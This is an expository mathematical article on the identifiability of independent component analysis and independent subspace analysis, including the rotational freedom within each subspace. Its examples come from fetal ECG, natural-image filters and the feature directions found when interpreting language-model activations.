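# Identifiability of independent subspace analysis up to rotation within each subspace

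## Independent components and what it means to identify them

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a family of statistical methods that split a random vector into groups of coordinates. The groups are independent of one another, but coordinates within a group may depend on each other. ISA grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), the special case in which every group has one coordinate. Both began in signal processing, where engineers wanted to recover separate signals from recordings that mixed them. Interpretability researchers, who study what the internals of a neural network represent, now face a problem of the same form. In each setting, an algorithm returns directions in a vector space, and it helps to know which of them the data determine before interpreting them.

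In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B short sentences that each named a clock time and a day of the week. They recorded the model's internal vector at the word for the day and ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them. The first axis mostly followed the clock time. The second and third spanned a plane in which the seven days formed a circle, which raises the question of whether either of these two axes means anything on its own.

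PCA's choice of axes depends on small irregularities in the positions of the seven days. If the days sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius $r$, the average of $r^2\cos^2(\theta - 2\pi k/7)$ over the corners would be $r^2/2$ for every angle $\theta$. The variance would then be the same along every line through the centre, and any two perpendicular axes in the plane would satisfy PCA equally well. The real points are slightly uneven, with neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart instead of 51.4°. A stronger criterion than variance might still single out two axes. The classical candidate is independence, which works for some data.

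### The mixing model

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce ICA with two people speaking at once in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on the distances:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2.$$

In matrix form this is $x = As$. The entries of $s$ are the sources, and $A$ is the mixing matrix, here square and invertible. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th column of $A$, then $x = \sum_i a_i s_i$, so changing a source moves $x$ along the corresponding column. The analyst observes only $x$. Without a further assumption, $x$ does not determine $A$ and $s$, because any invertible matrix $B$ gives another decomposition, $x = (AB^{-1})(Bs)$. ICA assumes that the sources are mutually independent, meaning that their joint probability density is the product of their separate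 densities.

Each source has two directions associated with it that are easy to confuse. In Hyvärinen and Oja's small numerical example, the columns of $A$ are $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, and inverting the matrix gives $s_1 = -\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac34 x_2$. The first source therefore moves the data along $(2,2)$, but the vector that recovers it from the data is $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$, which is perpendicular to the other source's column. These two vectors point in quite different directions, but they have the same direction once the data are in a suitable normal form, which is one reason to put the data in that form first.

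Forré (2026) asks in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* how much of the mixing matrix and the source distribution follows from the distribution of $x$ alone. Let $G$ be a set of invertible matrices. Then $A$ is identifiable up to $G$ if, whenever $As$ and $A's'$ both have the distribution of $x$ and meet the model's assumptions, $A' = AT$ for some $T$ in $G$. The smaller $G$ is, the more the distribution of $x$ determines about $A$, from only its size when $G$ contains all invertible matrices to $A$ itself when $G$ contains only the identity. This definition assumes that the distribution of $x$ is known exactly, so more data cannot fix a failure of identifiability.

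For ICA, $G$ can never shrink to the identity. Doubling a source and halving its column changes nothing in $x$, and neither does listing the sources in another order. For any permutation matrix $P$ and any invertible diagonal matrix $\Lambda$,

$$As = (AP\Lambda)(\Lambda^{-1}P^{-1}s),$$

and the new sources are as independent as the old ones. By convention, analysts remove most of the scaling freedom by giving every source unit variance. The sign remains, since a source and its negative have the same variance. What is left is the set of signed permutation matrices, which have a single nonzero entry, $+1$ or $-1$, in each row and column. There are $2^n n!$ of them for $n$ sources, so eight in the plane. Most authors simply call a model identifiable when nothing worse than this remains: Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, define the word as recovery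 up to relabelling and rescaling. Geometrically, the data then fix $n$ unlabelled lines through the origin. Which line comes first and which end of it counts as positive are matters of bookkeeping.

### Whitening

The normal form is whitened data, meaning data with zero mean and identity covariance. Assume that $x$ and $s$ have zero mean and that each source has unit variance. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of $x$ and set $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}x$. Then:

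$$\begin{aligned} &\mathrm{Cov}(s) = I, \quad \text{since the sources are independent with unit variance;}\\ &z = \tilde{A}s, \quad \text{where } \tilde{A} = \Sigma^{-1/2}A;\\ &I = \mathrm{Cov}(z) = \tilde{A}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s)\,\tilde{A}^{\mathsf T} = \tilde{A}\tilde{A}^{\mathsf T}. \end{aligned}$$

The last line shows that $\tilde{A}$ is orthogonal, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Its inverse equals its transpose, so the two directions attached to each source now coincide. A general $n \times n$ matrix has $n^2$ free entries and an orthogonal one has $n(n-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, which is why Hyvärinen and Oja remark that whitening solves half of the problem. In the plane, only a single angle and a possible reflection remain undetermined. The derivation used independence only to get $\mathrm{Cov}(s) = I$, so it also holds for dependent sources as long as they are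 uncorrelated.

Covariances cannot determine the missing angle, because rotating whitened data leaves the covariance at $I$. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) notes that PCA can impose independence only up to the second order. In a toy distribution from Hyvärinen and Oja, a point lands on $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$ with probability one quarter each. Its two coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent, since whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. If the axes are turned by 45°, the four points become the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the coordinates are two independent coin flips. The correlation is zero at every angle, but the coordinates are independent only at 45° and at angles that differ from it by a multiple of 90°.

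### Comon's theorem and the result behind it

Engineers were separating signals before anyone could say when the separation was unique. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, date the first working approach to 1985 and add that little was then known about why such techniques worked. Comon supplied the conditions in the early 1990s. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, give the theorem in its whitened form. Let $s$ have mutually independent components, at most one of them Gaussian, and let $y = Ms$ with $M$ orthogonal. Then three statements are equivalent:

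- the components of $y$ are pairwise independent;
- the components of $y$ are mutually independent;
- $M$ is a signed permutation matrix.

It follows that the mixing matrix is unique up to the order and signs of its columns. If $z = \tilde{A}s = \tilde{A}'s'$, then $s' = \tilde{A}'^{\mathsf T}\tilde{A}s$. The product $\tilde{A}'^{\mathsf T}\tilde{A}$ is orthogonal and $s'$ has independent components, so the product is a signed permutation. Any rotation that makes the coordinates of $z$ independent therefore recovers the sources up to order and sign.

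The identifiability result relies on an older theorem, which Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published independently in 1953. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be mutually independent variables, and let $v_1 = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $v_2 = \sum_i b_i u_i$ be two weighted sums of them. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, then every $u_i$ that appears in both sums ($a_i b_i \neq 0$) is Gaussian or constant. One would expect two sums that share a non-constant variable to be dependent, and the theorem shows that Gaussian variables are the only possible exception.

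The proof uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable $u$ is $\varphi_u(t) = \mathbb{E}[e^{itu}]$; it determines the distribution, and for independent variables it turns sums into products. The joint characteristic function of $v_1$ and $v_2$ therefore factorises in two ways, once because the $u_i$ are independent and once because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are. Taking logarithms near the origin, with $\psi_i = \log\varphi_{u_i}$, gives

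$$\sum_{i} \psi_i(a_i s + b_i t) = g(s) + h(t).$$

(In this formula $s$ and $t$ are real numbers.) Terms with $a_i = 0$ or $b_i = 0$ depend on only one argument and can move to the right-hand side. We shift $s$ and $t$ by small amounts that keep $a_n s + b_n t$ unchanged, then subtract the old equation from the new one. This cancels the last term on the left and turns each remaining $\psi_i$ into a difference of $\psi_i$ at two nearby points. The right-hand side is still a function of $s$ plus a function of $t$. Repeating this step removes every term on the left except one, and two further shifts, one in $s$ alone and one in $t$ alone, remove the right-hand side. A high-order difference of the remaining function is then zero everywhere near the origin, so the function is a polynomial of degree at most $n$.

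With two variables the degree is at most two, and a characteristic function whose logarithm is quadratic belongs to a Gaussian (or, in the degenerate case, to a constant). With more variables the proof needs Józef Marcinkiewicz's theorem that $e^{p(t)}$ is never a characteristic function when $p$ is a polynomial of degree above two. Variables whose coefficient pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ are proportional need separate treatment, because a single shift then cancels both terms. We can merge such variables into one and apply Harald Cramér's theorem that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if each of them is.

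Comon's theorem follows from Darmois–Skitovich. Suppose $y = Ms$ has pairwise independent components and $M$ is orthogonal but not a signed permutation. Then some column of $M$ has at least two nonzero entries. Another column must too, because if every other column had only one nonzero entry, orthogonality would force the first column to be zero in all of those rows, leaving it at most one nonzero entry. So at least two sources each enter two different components of $y$. Since those components are independent, Darmois–Skitovich implies that both sources are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one source is. The theorem can allow one Gaussian source because it has no other Gaussian to mix with.

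### Two Gaussian sources and two uniform ones

With two Gaussian sources the angle really is lost. Their joint density, at unit variance, is

$$p(s_1,s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotate by any angle $\theta$, so that $u_1 = s_1\cos\theta + s_2\sin\theta$ and $u_2 = -s_1\sin\theta + s_2\cos\theta$. The covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is $-\cos\theta\sin\theta + \sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The rotated pair is thus another pair of independent unit-variance Gaussians, with exactly the same joint density as the first. For any orthogonal $Q$, the mixing matrices $A$ and $AQ^{\mathsf T}$ produce the same distribution of $x$. Cardoso (2020) compresses this into one line of a lecture slide: "Rotation is invisible unless the model and the data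 are non Gaussian."

The loss of identifiability affects only the Gaussian sources, though. Suppose a mixture has two of them alongside several non-Gaussian ones. By Darmois–Skitovich, each non-Gaussian source can enter only one component of an independent solution, so its line is fixed. Only the two Gaussians can rotate into each other, so the data determine the plane they span but not the axes within it. ISA extends this pattern to dependent sources.

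Uniform sources behave differently. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform on $[-\sqrt3, \sqrt3]$, so that each has unit variance. Their joint density is uniform on a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of $A$, and whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, rotated by an unknown angle. Theis and Gruber (2004), in *Separability of analytic postnonlinear blind source separation with bounded sources*, use this picture for bounded sources in general. Independent bounded sources fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, and only a rescaling combined with a permutation keeps the sides parallel. If the square is tilted relative to the axes, the coordinates depend on each other. At 45°, for instance, the first coordinate is largest at a corner, where the second can take only one value.

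A search for the right tilt needs a number to optimise, and excess kurtosis is the traditional one. For a variable $y$ with zero mean and unit variance it equals $\mathbb{E}[y^4] - 3$, which is 0 for a Gaussian and $-1.2$ for a uniform variable. For a weighted sum of independent sources, kurtosis adds up with the fourth powers of the weights. The projection of the whitened square on a line at angle $\theta$ to the first source therefore has excess kurtosis

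$$-1.2\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta) = -0.9 - 0.3\cos 4\theta.$$

| Angle from a source axis | Excess kurtosis, uniform sources | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | 0 |

The curve for uniform sources reaches its minimum at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. These directions are the two source axes with both signs, so only a signed permutation remains ambiguous. Forré proves more generally that the absolute kurtosis of a unit-length combination never exceeds the largest absolute kurtosis among the sources, and equals it only on the axis of a source that attains this maximum.

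Kurtosis is convenient, but Comon's theorem does not depend on it. Forré gives a variable that takes the values $a$ and $-a$ with probability one sixth each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is exactly 0, although it is nothing like a Gaussian. Two such sources are identifiable, but a search that uses kurtosis alone would fail because the excess kurtosis is 0 in every direction. Nearly Gaussian sources cause a milder version of this problem in practice. If both have excess kurtosis 0.02, the value varies only between 0.01 and 0.02 across directions. In a modest sample, noise will hide that difference, so the algorithm may return the wrong axes even though the distribution determines the right ones.

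### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it represents each token by a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. Running the model on many texts and collecting the activations at a fixed layer gives a sample of a random vector $x$, to which we can apply ICA or ISA. The distribution of $x$ depends on the texts as well as on the network, which matters for any method that relies on independence. Gupta and colleagues made hour and day independent in their prompts by pairing 22 clock hours with all seven days. Hours and days aren't balanced this way in ordinary writing, where people mention Friday evenings more often than Tuesday evenings.

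A feature is something that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the day it mentions. Gupta and colleagues note that much interpretability work models features as directions in activation space. The activation is then roughly a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i$ measures how strongly it is present. This has the same form as $x = \sum_i a_i s_i$, but there may be more features than coordinates and they need not be independent, so Comon's theorem does not carry over directly. Some features may also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) places the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon, and an idealised heptagon, with seven equally likely points, has no independent axes. Two independent coordinates taking $p$ and $q$ values fill a grid of $pq$ points,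 and since seven is prime, all seven points would have to lie on a straight line, which the corners of a heptagon do not. The heptagon is far from Gaussian, but its kurtosis is $-1.5$ in every direction of the plane, so a search based on kurtosis cannot single out any direction.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a common tool for finding features. An SAE learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$, usually many more than the activation has coordinates, and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. In the basic version, a linear map followed by a cutoff at zero computes the strength $f_i$ of each direction. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |f_i|$, which pushes most strengths to zero. SAEs thus rely on sparsity where ICA relies on independence. The penalty depends on the choice of axes, since $\sum_i |f_i|$ is 1 for a point at distance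 1 along a dictionary direction but $\sqrt2$ if the same point lies halfway between two perpendicular directions and needs both. An SAE therefore returns particular directions whatever the distribution of activations. If that distribution is symmetric under rotation in some plane, rotating the whole dictionary within the plane leaves the average loss unchanged, and the random starting weights determine which directions the SAE returns.

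## Independent subspaces and the freedom inside each, 1998 to 2004

If a mixture contains two Gaussian sources, the data determine the plane they span but no axes within it. Sources that depend on each other lead to a similar result and are common in practice. Engineers encountered them while trying to record a fetal heartbeat.

### A heartbeat with three dimensions

Electrodes on a pregnant woman's skin pick up both her heartbeat and her child's, and her signal can be ten times as strong. In 1995, De Lathauwer, Callaerts and colleagues treated this as a source separation problem in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Source Subspace Separation*, using five electrodes near the child and three near the mother's heart. From a distance, an adult heart behaves roughly like an electric dipole that rotates in the chest. The dipole has a component along each of three axes, so the mother's heart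 supplies three source signals. The same heartbeat drives all three, so they depend on one another and violate ICA's assumption of mutual independence. Independence between the mother's signals and the child's is still a reasonable approximation.

For a doctor who wants to see the child's heartbeat, only the mother's total contribution to each electrode matters. The choice of three axes for her heart's dipole is arbitrary, and De Lathauwer and colleagues noted that the mutual position of her source components "has no physical meaning". Their method recovered a three-dimensional subspace for the mother and two signals for the child. PCA on the same eight recordings gave only two clear maternal signals. Its third signal was very noisy, and its fifth contained both heartbeats.

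De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) pointed out in *Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction by Blind Source Subspace Separation* that the freedom to rotate within a subspace also saves computing time. Several ICA algorithms search for the right rotation by turning one pair of axes at a time. Eight signals have 28 such pairs. If three signals belong to the mother's heart and two to the child's, three pairs lie within the mother's subspace and one within the child's, and the algorithm can skip those four rotations without losing any medical information.

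*Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Lahat, 2012) gives further examples. In brain recordings, the energies of responses to a stimulus can depend on each other because the responses start and stop at similar times. In astronomy, radiation from our galaxy obscures the cosmic microwave background. Several physical processes produce the galactic radiation, but the number of dimensions that separates it best need not equal the number of processes. The dimension of a group therefore does not reliably indicate how many physical parts it has, and splitting a group into single signals may not produce anything physical.

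### Components instead of sources

Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, proposed a common model for such cases. In ordinary ICA, the solution is unique when described by the lines that the columns of $A$ span instead of by the columns themselves. Cardoso extended this description to include planes and larger subspaces as well as lines. In an ECG example, a plane represented the mother's heart and a line represented the child's.

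In the resulting ISA model, the equation is still $x = As$ with an invertible $n \times n$ matrix $A$, but the sources now come in $m$ blocks. Write $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the $i$-th block, a vector of $k_i$ coordinates, and $A_i$ for the $k_i$ columns of $A$ that multiply it. Then

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{x}_i, \qquad \mathbf{x}_i = A_i\mathbf{s}_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} k_i = n.$$

The blocks $\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_m$ are mutually independent. Within a block, the coordinates may depend on each other in any way.

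Lahat, whose thesis Cardoso co-supervised, stresses the difference between $\mathbf{s}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_i$. The block $\mathbf{s}_i$ is a list of coordinates, so its values depend on the choice of basis. The component $\mathbf{x}_i$ is a vector in the space of the data. In the ECG case, it consists of the voltages that the mother's heart contributes at the electrodes, which do not depend on the axes used to describe the heart's dipole.

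The component can also be computed without reference to a basis. Let $B = A^{-1}$, and let $B_i$ be the $k_i$ rows of $B$ that recover the $i$-th block, so that $\mathbf{s}_i = B_i x$. Then

$$\mathbf{x}_i = A_iB_i\,x = P_i\,x, \qquad P_iA_i = A_i, \qquad P_iA_j = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i.$$

The matrix $P_i$ is a projector that leaves every vector in the $i$-th subspace unchanged and sends every vector in the other subspaces to zero.

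In general this projector is oblique, which means that it does not simply drop a perpendicular onto the subspace. Hyvärinen and Oja's two-source example has the columns $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, and the vector that recovers the first source is $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac34)$. The projector for that source is therefore

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac14 & \tfrac34\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & \tfrac32\\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac32\end{pmatrix}.$$

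The oblique projector maps $(2,2)$ to itself and $(3,1)$ to zero. Orthogonal projection onto the line through the origin and $(2,2)$ would map $(3,1)$ to $(2,2)$, mixing the second source into the estimate of the first. In whitened data the subspaces are perpendicular, so the two projectors coincide.

### Why the basis inside a block is free

Suppose $x = As$ is an ISA model. Choose any invertible $k_i \times k_i$ matrix $L_i$ for each block, and put these matrices along the diagonal of a larger matrix $L$, with zeros everywhere else. The following steps show that $L$ produces a second solution:

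1. Since $L^{-1}L$ is the identity, $x = As = (AL^{-1})(Ls)$.
2. The $i$-th block of $Ls$ is $L_i\mathbf{s}_i$, which depends on $\mathbf{s}_i$ and on no other block. Functions of independent vectors are independent, so the blocks of $Ls$ are mutually independent.
3. The matrix $AL^{-1}$ is invertible, and its $i$-th group of columns is $A_iL_i^{-1}$. These columns are combinations of the columns of $A_i$ and span the same subspace.

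The pair $(AL^{-1}, Ls)$ therefore meets all the assumptions of ISA and produces exactly the same observations as $(A, s)$. For blocks of size 1, each $L_i$ is a nonzero number, which gives the scaling freedom of ICA.

The derivation makes no assumption about the distribution of $\mathbf{s}_i$. However non-Gaussian a block is, the blocks remain independent under any choice of basis inside it. Rotating the coordinates of a general block can visibly change their joint distribution, whereas rotating two Gaussian sources does not. A density that is not rotation-invariant could therefore be used to choose a basis, but only with an assumption that ISA does not make.

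The same freedom leaves too few equations to determine $A$ uniquely. Lahat assumes Gaussian sources whose covariance changes from one stretch of the recording to the next, and estimates $A$ by maximum likelihood. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives one matrix equation for each ordered pair of blocks. The equations for pairs of different blocks restrict $A$, but the equation for a block paired with itself reduces to $I = I$. This leaves $n^2 - \sum_i k_i^2$ equations for the $n^2$ unknown entries of $A$, and the shortfall equals the number of free entries in the matrices $L_i$.

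Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components*, drew the practical conclusion that one should estimate subspaces from the start. They simulated six related mixtures at once, each with blocks of size 1, 4 and 5. One version of their algorithm knew the block sizes. The other treated all ten sources as separate and sorted them into blocks only at the end. The normalised squared error in the recovered components was about twice as large in the second version:

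| Block size | Error with the true blocks | Error with single sources, grouped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0029 | 0.0058 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |

The algorithm recovered even the one-dimensional component less accurately when it tried to split the neighbouring components. The simulations used Gaussian data that satisfy the model exactly, so the factor of two may not hold for real recordings.

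### Whitening reduces the freedom to rotations

Whitening removes part of the freedom. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz note in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that both the data and the sources can be assumed white without loss of generality. Different blocks are uncorrelated because they are independent. Within a block, choosing $L_i = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{s}_i)^{-1/2}$ makes the coordinates uncorrelated with unit variance, and the derivation above allows this choice. $A$ is then orthogonal, by the same calculation as in ICA.

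If a second solution $Ls$ is to be white as well, each block must satisfy

$$I = \mathrm{Cov}(L_i\mathbf{s}_i) = L_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{s}_i)\,L_i^{\mathsf T} = L_iL_i^{\mathsf T},$$

so $L_i$ is orthogonal. As with the mixing matrix in ICA, the number of free parameters for a block of size $k$ falls from $k^2$ to $k(k-1)/2$, because the symmetric equation $L_iL_i^{\mathsf T} = I$ amounts to $k(k+1)/2$ separate conditions.

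| Block size $k$ | Invertible transforms, $k^2$ | Orthogonal transforms, $k(k-1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 |

When a subspace has dimension $k = 1$, only the sign of its component is undetermined. For $k \geq 2$ there are infinitely many solutions, and each can be rotated continuously into others. The subspace for the mother's heart has $k = 3$, which leaves three angles undetermined.

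This reduction comes from whitening, a convention that excludes every basis with correlated or unequally scaled coordinates, and is not evidence from the data against those bases. Two directions that are perpendicular in a whitened block can meet at a different angle in the original space.

In practice the covariance is also an estimate. Lahat warns that the rotation that follows whitening cannot correct an error made in whitening. Methods that whiten first can therefore be less accurate than methods that estimate $A$ directly, although both leave the same freedom inside each block.

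### A block turned by 30 degrees

A small example in three dimensions makes the freedom concrete. Take whitened data and an orthogonal mixing matrix with the columns

$$a_1 = \tfrac13(2,2,1), \qquad a_2 = \tfrac13(-2,1,2), \qquad a_3 = \tfrac13(1,-2,2).$$

The first two sources form a block and the third is on its own. For source values $s = (2,1,1)$, the block contributes $2a_1 + a_2 = \tfrac13(2,5,4)$ and the third source contributes $a_3$. Their sum is the observation $x = (1,1,2)$.

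Now turn the axes of the block by 30°. With $\cos 30° \approx 0.866$ and $\sin 30° = 0.5$, the new coordinates are

$$\begin{aligned} s_1' &= 0.866\,s_1 + 0.5\,s_2 \approx 2.232,\\ s_2' &= -0.5\,s_1 + 0.866\,s_2 \approx -0.134, \end{aligned}$$

and the new columns are $a_1' = 0.866\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$ and $a_2' = -0.5\,a_1 + 0.866\,a_2$. The table compares this rotation with a shear, an invertible change that is not orthogonal. It replaces $s_1$ by $s_1 + s_2$ and $a_2$ by $a_2 - a_1$.

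| | Original | Rotated by 30° | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the block | (2, 1) | (2.232, −0.134) | (3, 1) |
| First basis vector | (0.667, 0.667, 0.333) | (0.244, 0.744, 0.622) | (0.667, 0.667, 0.333) |
| Second basis vector | (−0.667, 0.333, 0.667) | (−0.911, −0.045, 0.411) | (−1.333, −0.333, 0.333) |
| Block's contribution to $x$ | (0.667, 1.667, 1.333) | (0.667, 1.667, 1.333) | (0.667, 1.667, 1.333) |
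| Squared norm of the coordinates | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The contribution to $x$ is the same in all three cases, and the third source does not change, so $x$ stays at $(1,1,2)$. The two basis vectors also span the same plane in each case. The rotation preserves the norm of the coordinates, but the shear changes it and gives the first coordinate a variance of 2, which violates the whitening convention.

The second coordinate is hard to interpret because its value depends on the choice of basis. It is 1 in the original basis but slightly negative after the rotation. An angle of 26.6° would make it exactly zero, leaving only the first coordinate nonzero. Such an angle exists for any single observation, so finding one coordinate of a block inactive on a particular input isn't informative.

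The projector is unaffected, and the proof takes one line. Let $V$ be the matrix with orthonormal columns $a_1$ and $a_2$. The projector onto their plane is $VV^{\mathsf T}$. A rotation of the basis replaces $V$ by $VQ$ for some orthogonal $Q$, and

$$(VQ)(VQ)^{\mathsf T} = VQQ^{\mathsf T}V^{\mathsf T} = VV^{\mathsf T}.$$

In the example, both the original columns and the rotated ones give

$$VV^{\mathsf T} = \frac19\begin{pmatrix}8&2&-2\\2&5&4\\-2&4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

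which maps $x = (1,1,2)$ to $\tfrac13(2,5,4)$, the block's contribution. The squared length of that vector is 5, so the norm of the block is available without choosing any basis.

For the sheared basis, $VV^{\mathsf T}$ is no longer a projector, because the columns of $V$ are not orthonormal. The general formula $V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}$ still gives the same matrix as before. The oblique projector $P_i = A_iB_i$ also stays the same under a change of basis $L_i$. The change turns $A_i$ into $A_iL_i^{-1}$ and $B_i$ into $L_iB_i$, and $L_i^{-1}$ and $L_i$ cancel in the product.

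### Feature subspaces in natural images

The name independent subspace analysis goes back to a study of photographs of natural scenes, *Independent subspace analysis shows emergence of phase and shift invariant features* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 1999). A linear filter is a pattern of weights over the pixels of a small image patch, and its response is the weighted sum of the pixel values. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown in the 1990s that making the responses of single filters as independent as possible produces short striped patterns with a definite position, orientation and stripe width. These filters resemble the patterns to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. Complex cells, also in the visual cortex, are less selective and respond to a striped pattern whether a light or a dark stripe falls on a given spot.

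Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, obtained features similar to those of complex cells by grouping the filters. They maximised the independence between the norms of the projections onto subspaces, and used each norm as the value of one feature. Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be whitened image patches, let $W = A^{-1}$, and let the rows of $W_i$ be the filters of block $i$. The log-likelihood then has the form

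$$\log \mathcal{L}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_i\!\left(\lVert W_i z_t\rVert^2\right) + N\log\lvert\det W\rvert,$$

where $p_i$ is the density of the block, written as a function of its squared norm. If an orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns the filters of a block into $QW_i$, then $\lVert QW_iz_t\rVert = \lVert W_iz_t\rVert$ for every patch, and $\lvert\det W\rvert$ doesn't change either. All rotated versions of a block have exactly the same likelihood, on a sample of any size.

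This matters for the filters in the published figures, which appear in groups of four, one group per subspace. Each picture shows one of infinitely many bases that fit equally well, and the starting values of the optimisation determine which one. Filters in a group have roughly the same orientation and stripe width but differ in phase, the position of the stripes within the pattern. Any combination of them also has about the same orientation and stripe width, so a viewer can trust those two properties, but not the phase of an individual filter, which depends on the basis shown.

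An idealised pair of filters shows why. Ignore the fading at the edges and let the two filters be $\cos(\omega u)$ and $\sin(\omega u)$, where $u$ is the position across the stripes. A rotation by $\theta$ turns the first one into

$$\cos\theta\cos(\omega u) + \sin\theta\sin(\omega u) = \cos(\omega u - \theta),$$

which is the same striped pattern shifted sideways. If the image is itself a striped pattern of contrast $c$ and phase $\varphi$, then the two responses are proportional to $c\cos\varphi$ and $c\sin\varphi$. Both change as the pattern slides across the patch. Their norm is proportional to $c$ at every phase, which is the invariance that Hyvärinen and Hoyer were after.

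Hyvärinen and Hoyer's model is narrower than Cardoso's, however. Its density depends only on the norm, so it is spherically symmetric, meaning that rotating the block leaves it unchanged. Szabó and colleagues point out that this is a special case of ISA, which allows any density inside a block. The likelihood is flat because of the form chosen for $p_i$. It would be flat even if some directions of a subspace were special in the image data, so its flatness is not evidence that the data have no such directions.

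Running ordinary ICA instead does not remove the rotational ambiguity when a block is spherically symmetric. All projections of such a block onto lines through the centre have the same distribution, and hence the same entropy. ICA on whitened data can work by minimising the sum of the coordinates' entropies. Szabó and colleagues use the equal entropies to prove that the true source coordinates attain this minimum when the blocks are spherically symmetric. Any rotation of the coordinates within a block attains it too, because entropy is the same in every direction there. The algorithm still returns one definite direction per coordinate, and its output does not show that the choice is arbitrary.

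### Theis's uniqueness theorem

Changes of basis inside a block are always possible, but the derivation above doesn't exclude other changes. If a transform that mixes two blocks could also produce independent blocks, the subspaces would be ambiguous and reporting a projector would have little point. In *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis*, Theis (2004) proved a uniqueness result for blocks of equal and known size, using Sudhish Ghurye and Ingram Olkin's vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

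The vector version replaces the numerical weights with matrices. Let $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_m$ be independent $k$-dimensional random vectors, and let $\mathbf{v}_1 = \sum_i C_i\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_2 = \sum_i D_i\mathbf{u}_i$, where every $C_i$ and $D_i$ is zero or invertible. If $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are independent, then every $\mathbf{u}_i$ for which $C_i$ and $D_i$ are both invertible is Gaussian.

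Uniqueness follows much as it did for Comon's theorem. Suppose that $s$ and $s' = Ts$ both consist of independent blocks of size $k$, that no block of $s$ is Gaussian, and that each $k \times k$ piece $T_{ij}$ of $T$ is zero or invertible. Then $\mathbf{s}'_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\mathbf{s}_j$. If a column of pieces had two nonzero entries, the block $\mathbf{s}_j$ would enter two independent blocks of $s'$ and would have to be Gaussian. Each column therefore has at most one nonzero piece, and since $T$ is invertible, every column and every row has exactly one. So $T$ only reorders the blocks and changes the basis inside each, which is the freedom already known. *Multidimensional independent component analysis using characteristic functions* (Theis, 2005) later gave a more elementary proof for equally sized subspaces by expressing the independence of the blocks as a factorisation of characteristic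 functions.

The requirement that each piece be zero or invertible is easy to overlook, though Szabó and colleagues state it explicitly in their own proof for complex-valued sources. Without it, the conclusion can fail. For example, four independent uniform sources can be grouped as $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, or as $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Both groupings consist of two independent, non-Gaussian blocks of size 2, but they span different planes. The transform between them sends one source from each old block to each new block, so all four of its pieces have rank one, and the theorem does not apply.

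Identifiability fails in this example because each block of sources can be split into smaller independent blocks. But the theorem places its condition on $T$, the unknown transform between two solutions, and an analyst with only one solution cannot inspect $T$. Proofs from 2006 on put the condition on the sources instead and do not require the block sizes to be known in advance.

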